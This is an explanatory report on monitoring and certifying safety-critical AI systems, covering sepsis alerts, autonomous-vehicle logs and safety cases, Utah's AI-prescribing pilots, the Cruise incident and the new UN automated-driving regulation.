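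A maker that tests for deterioration every week, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. One remedy is to keep a running total, called a CUSUM chart. Suppose a maker normally learns of ten missed cases a week. Each week, it adds the number of misses to the total and subtracts 12, never letting the total fall below zero. It investigates if the total reaches 15. In normal weeks the total stays near zero. A single week with 15 misses could easily be chance, but if the average rises to 15, the total will usually reach the limit in five or six weeks.

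### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed the patients monitored by the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which also did poorly in outside validation. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent as the pandemic began, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

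Part of the increase occurred because hospitals had postponed planned operations and so had fewer patients. If none of the missing 35 per cent would have had an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9 to about 14 per cent. The rest of the increase probably came from patients with COVID-19, which causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does.

These figures show that inputs and outputs changed, but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some were surely right, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But nurses who were already overworked had to respond to more than twice as many alerts per patient, so Michigan's decision was reasonable even without a measured fall in accuracy. An authority could write a similar condition into a licence, for example by requiring a review whenever the alert rate doubles.

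### What a log has to contain

Driving systems make millions of decisions, and their makers may record that an error occurred but not what kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that such logs can support over-optimistic claims, even when the assessment method is designed to be cautious.

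They consider a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In their example log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. If only 100 of the decisions involved real danger (an invented figure), the monitor might have missed between none and 4 per cent of the dangers, and its overall accuracy would be 99.992 per cent in every case.

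Salako and Muhammad then apply conservative Bayesian inference to the total error rate. Their assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants 95 per cent confidence in a less strict limit. The detail of the log makes no difference until the monitor makes an error. In one comparison, after a single error, an assessor who knows what kind of error it was needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while an assessor who knows only that there was an error calculates that about a thousandth as many are enough.

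A good monitor might make almost all its errors in one direction. Suppose an assessor has evidence that good monitors occasionally err, but none that they ever miss a danger. If the log doesn't specify the type of error, the monitor could still be good, because the error may have been a false alarm. If the log shows a missed danger, the least favourable reading is that a good monitor would never have made that error, so this monitor must be bad. Unless the assessor can rule out that reading, no amount of further driving will restore confidence in the monitor. Evidence that even the best monitors sometimes make each kind of error makes recovery possible, but it still takes far longer than an assessor would expect from a log that doesn't specify the type of error.

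When the kinds of error are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. Two errors, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad use illustrative numbers and do not convert errors per decision into accidents per hour. They also assume that every error has the right label, and their results apply only until the software or its surroundings change.

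A better remedy is to record the missing details from the start. Most entries in the table follow Salako and Muhammad's description of a usable log.

| What to record for each decision | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Keeping results from different releases apart |
| Type of road, weather, light and speed | Comparing use with the approved operating domain, and finding where errors cluster |
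| Sensor data leading up to the decision | Reconstructing what would have happened otherwise |
| The system's output | Separating false alarms from missed dangers |
| The correct answer, and whether someone observed or reconstructed it | Judging how far to trust the label |
| Anything a driver, doctor or remote operator did | Finding errors that a person corrected |

The correct answer is hardest to establish when the monitor has intervened. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, someone has to work out from the earlier sensor data whether it would have crashed without braking. That requires simulating the car and the other road users, so the answer is only as accurate as the simulation.

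Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that recording every decision in full may be impractical, but cite a large American field trial of connected cars that came close to doing so. It recorded data ten times a second along with video, and analysts later sorted the warnings into valid, false and missed. A cheaper system might save its recordings only after hard braking or a collision. But this system would miss a car that passes too close to a cyclist it failed to detect, without braking hard or colliding, so the maker also needs to save and review a random sample of uneventful driving.

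### Utah's staged permission for prescribing

An authority that cannot get enough evidence before release can permit limited use under close supervision, then loosen the supervision as results come in. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults based on a questionnaire and a face scan. The app can choose only from approved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

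ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages in its pilot. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second, with up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a tenth of the prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same stages but reports daily reviews in the second and weekly sampling in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

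By the rule for failure-free tests, n patients without a serious event show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n:

- 100 patients: 3/100 = 3 per cent
- 500 patients: 3/500 = 0.6 per cent

A rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 60 serious events among the next 10,000 patients. The true rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for that is decades of experience with acne creams, not the pilot. The result from the first 100 patients is weaker still, because it applies to the app together with two physicians, who can stop a dangerous prescription before it does harm. If the limit of 500 includes those patients, only 400 will have tested the app by itself, and the bound is 0.75 per cent.

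A sample this small also can't show precisely whether the app meets the agreement target. If the physicians disagree with five prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent. Some of the disagreements may be trivial and others dangerous, so the count alone is a poor measure of safety. Physicians who see the app's suggestion before deciding for themselves may also agree too readily, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

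Sampling a tenth of the cases will miss many rare errors. If the app makes one serious error per 1,000 patients and treats 5,000, a physician reviewing the sample has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of the five errors. Patients' complaints about side effects will reveal some of the others. But a patient whose skin cancer the app has misdiagnosed as acne may notice nothing wrong for months.

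The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds some protection. The permission lasts twelve months, the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and state-vetted outside auditors can check its data. The agreement specifies that it is not an endorsement, and it waives only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the agreement leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

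In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of a similar pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. The department receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Doctronic's reviewers also score each disagreement for risk, which is more informative than a simple percentage.

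Utah is now drafting a permanent law. The November draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot has meaningful review.

### Duties to report

The new UN regulation on automated driving, number 185 (UNECE, 2026), is due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to monitor their systems continuously, record data and report certain occurrences to the authorities. An annex explains which occurrences they must report. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise that explanation, links the reports to analysis of the causes and to later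 updates of the system.

Reporting duties work best for events that are hard to overlook. A manufacturer will know about a crash, but it can report a near miss only if the car's sensors or a person detected it. The authority also needs to know how far the fleet has driven, as it does with crash counts.

American device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. This requirement works better for a broken pump than for software that reads scans, because when the software misses a tumour, the radiologist may have missed it too, and perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software.

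In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, following a meeting of its digital health advisers the year before. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists some of the questions, including which measures and time periods to use and how to combine automatic monitoring with review by human experts. The request created no new duties, so how closely a maker watches for drift still depends largely on its own quality system and any conditions attached to its device.

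### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department had learned from another government agency that the taxi moved again after first stopping. A review that Cruise commissioned concluded that its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a bad internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

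In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, they had a 61 to 95 per cent chance of covering that distance without such an event, so a clean record would have been very weak evidence about this fault.

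The fault in this case had been in the software all along rather than arising through drift, and monitoring in service found it only because someone was badly hurt. The recall dealt with the fault, but the suspension was also about whether the authority could trust what the company told it. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An authority that relies on incident reports therefore needs the right to obtain the original recordings. It should use that right for some minor incidents too, since a company can most easily describe those as harmless.

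## How a safety case is built and how a regulator tests it

A safety case joins a system's hazard analysis, test results, development records and monitoring plan in a single argument, so that an authority can look for dangers that none of them covers. Such dangers can remain even when each part is sound. British nuclear operators have long had to write a safety case, and new UN rules require one for self-driving cars.

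### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes trustworthy facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

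A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats each defeater as a separate claim, attached to the part of the argument it calls into question. The developer has to refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Either way it stays on record, so a reviewer who has the same doubt can see how the developer dealt with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect each step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. They also distinguish what a test measured from the conclusion people want to draw. For example, "the component missed no signs in 15,000 recorded approaches" is a measured claim. Getting from there to a useful claim, such as "the component will miss no more than one sign in 5,000 in service", takes an argument about statistics and about where the recordings came from.

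### A safety case for the runway alert

A short safety case for the runway-sign system could support its main claim with five subclaims. The evidence is invented, but the targets come from Pai's analysis.

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The alert is safe enough as a pilot aid at the approved airports** | All five claims below are true | |
| 1. One malfunction in 1,000 flight hours is tolerable | Pilots still look out for signs themselves | Hazard analysis, simulator sessions with crews |
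| 2. The learned component misses no more than one sign in 5,000 | It missed none in 15,000 approaches | Recordings and test log |
| 3. The camera, controller and display stay within their share of the allowance | Engineers built and checked them by conventional methods | Reliability data, traced requirements, tests |
| 4. False alerts are too rare for crews to start ignoring the alert | There were few false alerts in a long trial | Trial on aircraft in service |
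| 5. Crews use the alert only in conditions like those of the tests | The software switches it off elsewhere | Tests of the switch, airport list |

Without the fourth claim, the main step would not be deductive, because a detector that always reports a sign satisfies the second claim perfectly.

Suppose a reviewer asks how the developer collected the 15,000 approaches. The network ran silently on airliners, and to save storage, the recorder kept the video only if the network reported a sign in at least one image. If low sun hid a sign for the whole approach, the network reported nothing and the recorder deleted the video. The test set therefore leaves out the most important failures, those in which the network missed the sign in every image.

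This defeater leaves the second claim unsupported, even though the test log is accurate and the calculation is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether the evidence would also support the opposite claim, and here it would. A component that misses one sign in 500 because of low sun would pass these 15,000 approaches as easily as a perfect one, so the clean result is almost no help in telling which of them the developer has built.

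The developer can check for unsaved approaches by comparing the aircraft's recorded positions with airport maps. Suppose the maps show that the aircraft passed 15,030 signs, but the recorder saved only 15,000 approaches. If the network missed the sign in all the other 30, the true miss rate is 30 in 15,030, or about one in 500, which is ten times the limit. The other four claims are unaffected, but the main claim depends on all five. The developer could retrain the network and collect new recordings, or exclude low sun from the operating domain. Excluding it would require new evidence for the fifth claim, because the software would have to recognise low sun and switch the alert off.

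### The UN driving regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 shares its technical basis and is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that can ask a person to take over.

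The regulation combines several kinds of evidence.

| Part | What the maker provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Procedures for finding and controlling risks over the system's whole life | Audits them |
| Testing | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | Assesses the methods, including the simulator's credibility, and the coverage of scenarios |
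| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Reviews it |
| Confirmatory tests | A vehicle or a simulation | Runs tests of its own |
| Monitoring in use | Continuous monitoring, stored data and reports of safety events | Reviews the reports and follows them up |

Confirmatory tests let the authority try the system itself. In April the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors should choose them. The choice depends on the driving function, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and assessors may also consider the maker's specific safety claims. Tests can take place inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, assessors could test a motorway system outside its domain by checking that it does not start on a city street.

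An authority will run far too few of these tests to measure a failure rate. By the rule for failure-free tests, 50 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 per cent. The tests are more useful for checking particular claims in the safety case. The authority can also run them in simulation, but if it uses the maker's simulator, the tests will reproduce any errors in that simulator.

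The regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect in roughly a month, but the United Nations opened a six-month objection period on 30 July, which runs until about 30 January 2027. A country that accepts the regulation can still notify the UN that it will not apply it from that date.

Guidance on how to interpret the rules will probably arrive after the rules themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party sent a revised draft to the forum's November session for discussion, with possible adoption in March 2027. Authorities may therefore have to judge the first applications using draft guidance. The regulation also has gaps. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found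 requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

A fixed test has a set procedure and a pass mark, such as stopping for a child-sized dummy at 30 miles per hour. The new UN rules contain few fixed tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the global text but objected to much of the draft.

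Its main argument is that the draft is not objective. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that a maker can establish for itself whether a car complies. The draft does not define how good a careful driver is, how to show that a system is equivalent, or how many scenarios are enough. The alliance warns that makers could have to keep testing indefinitely. It adds that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, and that an outside reviewer does not solve this. Two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case, which should not happen when competent laboratories test whether a car hits a dummy.

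Fixed tests are also quicker to run, and their results are harder to argue with. A well-written safety case can make weak evidence look convincing, but a system that hits a test dummy fails regardless of what its developer argues.

Fixed tests cover only the dangers that the people writing them foresaw. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian after another car threw her into its path, and an official test list would probably not have included that, though a safety case could have missed it too. Developers can also train a network on published tests. If a test always uses the same ten dummies, a network may learn to recognise those ten and still miss a person in a wheelchair. Finally, an official test cannot be long enough to show that a system's failure rate is low.

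Makers also use different designs, with different weaknesses. A car that relies on cameras alone needs strong evidence about glare, and one that also uses lasers may need more evidence about how it resolves conflicting readings, so a single list of tests will suit neither very well. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) recommends safety cases partly because they allow alternative ways of making a vehicle safe while still giving the regulator a full record to examine.

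The alliance's own proposal is also vague. The alliance wants objective measures for each scenario but acknowledges that the research is unfinished. In the meantime it prefers "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than careful driving. It also objects to some of the draft's firmest rules, including one that the system must not cause collisions, because no driving system can guarantee that. It accepts safety cases in principle, but would have American regulators audit them as documents, without making approval a condition of sale.

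Governments are taking different approaches. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions to suit China's system. The Netherlands suggested in October that authorities regulate AI in vehicles through the maker's organisational processes. This would avoid AI tests for individual products and reapproval of each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Dutch idea would make updates easier but also remove a check that can catch a bad one. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

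The two methods work best together. The preamble to the EU's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex) already provides for both set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the maker's safety concept. A car should fail if it hits a dummy in an ordinary crossing test, however good its safety case is. Passing is only a minimum, so the authority still needs the safety case to find out what the test left out.

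The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the start of a framework that has to develop, not as final proof that the technology is safe. The federation wants authorities to monitor results on the road closely and change the rules as evidence accumulates. It also points out that the owner of a car that can drive itself may not understand when to take over. Drivers confuse assistance features with systems that do all the driving. The federation opposes shifting responsibility to the user while the system is in control.

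These concerns suggest that a safety case should claim that ordinary buyers will use the system the way its testers assumed. A developer could easily leave this claim out. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a full safety case is usually too long for the people who will use the system, so they want evaluators to write a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions.

### How an assessor can challenge a case

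Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in safety case work. A developer trying to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion, and a reviewer who starts from the finished argument may develop the same bias. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that assurance can address the wrong risks or use techniques that are too weak. A common mistake is to define the system as the algorithm alone, leaving out the people who use it and the process for delivering updates.

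They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. This suggests that an assessor with a week to spend on the runway case should start with the first claim, that a missing alert is a minor failure, before checking the arithmetic supporting the second.

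**Withheld test data.** An authority can test a component on recordings that the developer has never had, and these are useful only while they stay secret. Suppose the authority collects 3,000 approaches with its own equipment and rejects the developer's claim if the component misses three or more signs. A component that misses one sign in 500 would miss about six on average, and the authority would reject it 94 per cent of the time. A component that just meets the target of one in 5,000 would fail by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The set is far too small to prove the developer's claim, but it can reveal a miss rate ten times higher than claimed.

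**Repeated analyses.** The assessor can also redo the calculation from the developer's raw data, changing one choice at a time. Suppose the developer left out 40 approaches because the camera lens was dirty, and the component missed the sign in six of them. Including them gives six misses in 15,040, or about one in 2,500, which is twice the limit. The exclusion might be justified if the aircraft detects a dirty lens and warns the crew, but otherwise those approaches belong in the result.

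A developer who knows the tests in advance can prepare for them, which is a reason to choose some without notice. Suppose a car's safety case lists 1,000 scenarios, and the car would now fail 20 of them. An assessor who picks 50 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But if ten of the failures are among the 50 scenarios with low sun, and the assessor suspects a weakness there, testing ten of those 50 at random gives a 92 per cent chance. This is a good reason to choose confirmatory tests after reading the safety case. The result is a poor guide to the overall failure rate, because the assessor chose scenarios where failure seemed more likely.

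**Access to failures and logs.** The assessor needs to see each failed test, including those of earlier versions. A summary that reports 12 misses does not show whether the component missed 12 different signs or the same sign 12 times, and these problems need different repairs. The assessor also needs the discarded training runs and records of when a person had to step in. The Cruise case showed that it needs the original recordings as well.

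**Independent reviewers.** The draft global text called for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the text did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is liable if the reviewer approves a case and the system later proves unsafe. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, as the car industry's ISO 26262 standard does. Internal reviewers know the system better and can easily see confidential material, but their employer loses money if they delay a launch. Outside reviewers have a similar conflict of interest if the maker chooses and pays them. An authority could reduce this conflict by choosing the reviewer itself and charging the maker for the review.

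Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases for bringing out opposing views. Counter-cases also help reduce confirmation bias, because they give someone the job of finding defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong).

If two reviewers work separately, comparing their results also gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's defeaters, so 10 is probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This estimate assumes that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Usually some are much subtler and both reviewers miss them, so the true number is likely to be higher.

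### Where nuclear principles need new guidance

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges safety cases against a published set of safety assessment principles. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study commissioned by ONR, examined whether those principles still work for learned systems. It concluded that the principles are strong, but that the guidance under them needs interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone can apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

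One gap concerns the principles' expectation that people understand how a safety system works. The study proposes distinguishing three levels of understanding for learned systems. It also calls for new guidance on data and on safety and security cases.

ONR uses a "two-legged" approach for computer systems. One leg is production excellence, or evidence that the developer built the system well. The other is independent confidence-building measures, in which people separate from the supplier examine and test the finished product. The approach suits learned components because their development records cannot establish an error rate by themselves, but both legs need new content.

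The study is more than five years old and assumes that models stop learning before deployment. It recommended that ONR not only rewrite documents but also take part in developing standards, work on designs that limit what a learned component can do, and help the industry build its skills.

### Whether confidence in a whole case can be a number

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to show how safe the system is and how confident an assessor can be in that conclusion. This confidence can be expressed as a probability.

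For a single claim with good test data, such as the second claim in the runway case, statistics can supply the number. For the whole case, somebody has to combine numbers of very different kinds. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the confidence that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent

If a safety case depends on five claims and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, confidence in the whole case is 75 per cent if the doubts never overlap and 95 per cent if they always occur together. Because nobody knows how the doubts are related, 75 per cent is the safe figure to use. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in the whole case, the assessor would need 99 per cent confidence in each of the five claims, or 99.95 per cent in each of a hundred.

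The calculation shows how quickly small doubts add up, but it has serious weaknesses as a pass mark. A developer could raise the total without any new evidence by merging two claims into one and giving the combined claim the same 95 per cent. The figure for the first claim, that a missing alert is only a minor failure, is one person's judgement, and another expert might honestly choose 80 per cent. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out every defeater nobody has thought of. Before the reviewer asked about the recorder, the developer would have given the second claim 95 per cent, with statistics to support it.

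Even so, the assessor cannot ignore the doubt, because it can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the component misses one sign in 5,000, and thinks that it misses one in 10 if the argument is wrong. The expected miss rate is then

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0052

or about one sign in 190. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 per cent doubt, so making the network slightly better would hardly help, while settling the doubt would help a great deal. For a target like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, even a 1 per cent chance that the true rate is 10⁻⁶ puts the expected rate about ten times over the limit.

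Numbers are therefore most useful for deciding which part of the case to examine next. To make the decision itself, an authority would learn more from a confidence figure for each measured claim and a list of the defeaters that remain open. For the rest of the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby require that the assessor can think of no new information that would change the conclusion. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the assessor's imagination and knowledge, so an inexperienced assessor could meet it too easily.

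### When the authority depends on the developer

A regulator can check data supplied by the developer, but if it also relies on the developer's expertise, it may not know what to ask. In the best-known example, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on it was adequate.

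The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no country can yet assess safety cases for automated driving in the depth that the global text expects. The alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but its claim is plausible. A lack of expertise would count equally against the alliance's preferred alternative, auditing safety cases after cars are on sale, because that takes the same expertise as reviewing them beforehand.

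Mutual recognition makes each authority's competence more important. Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft UN regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. This saves small countries from repeating the work, but a maker could apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding and then sell the car in every participating country.

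Some new designs will be harder for outsiders to assess. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding what the car should do. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns, including how hard it is to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. A safety case for a conventional design can have one claim about detecting pedestrians and another about braking for them, but an end-to-end model may have no internal point where anyone can test the first claim separately. Britain has also examined approving a driving system as a separate product that different carmakers could install, and noted that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

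Confidentiality limits how much an authority can use what it learns from one application when assessing the next. The alliance wants assessors to judge each system only against the regulation, without using what they learned from a competitor's product. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but an assessor who has found a fault in one company's recorder should be free to ask every other company how its recorder works, because the question reveals nothing about the first company's design.

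American makers also worry that courts will use their safety cases against them. The alliance wants rules that stop internal safety analyses from counting as admissions in a lawsuit. Without some protection, a company's lawyers may advise engineers not to write down their doubts, and a safety case without recorded defeaters is much less useful to an assessor. But full protection would also shield a company that recorded a serious hazard and sold the car anyway. A better rule would protect only the doubts that the maker investigated and disclosed to the authority.

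Authorities can close part of the gap by pooling what they know. A UN workshop on applying the new driving rules first met on 15 October 2026 and will run until November 2028 so that countries can compare their experience and interpretations. If they also shared the defeaters they had found, with the makers' names removed, an authority reviewing its first automated car could start from a list of questions that had exposed weaknesses elsewhere.
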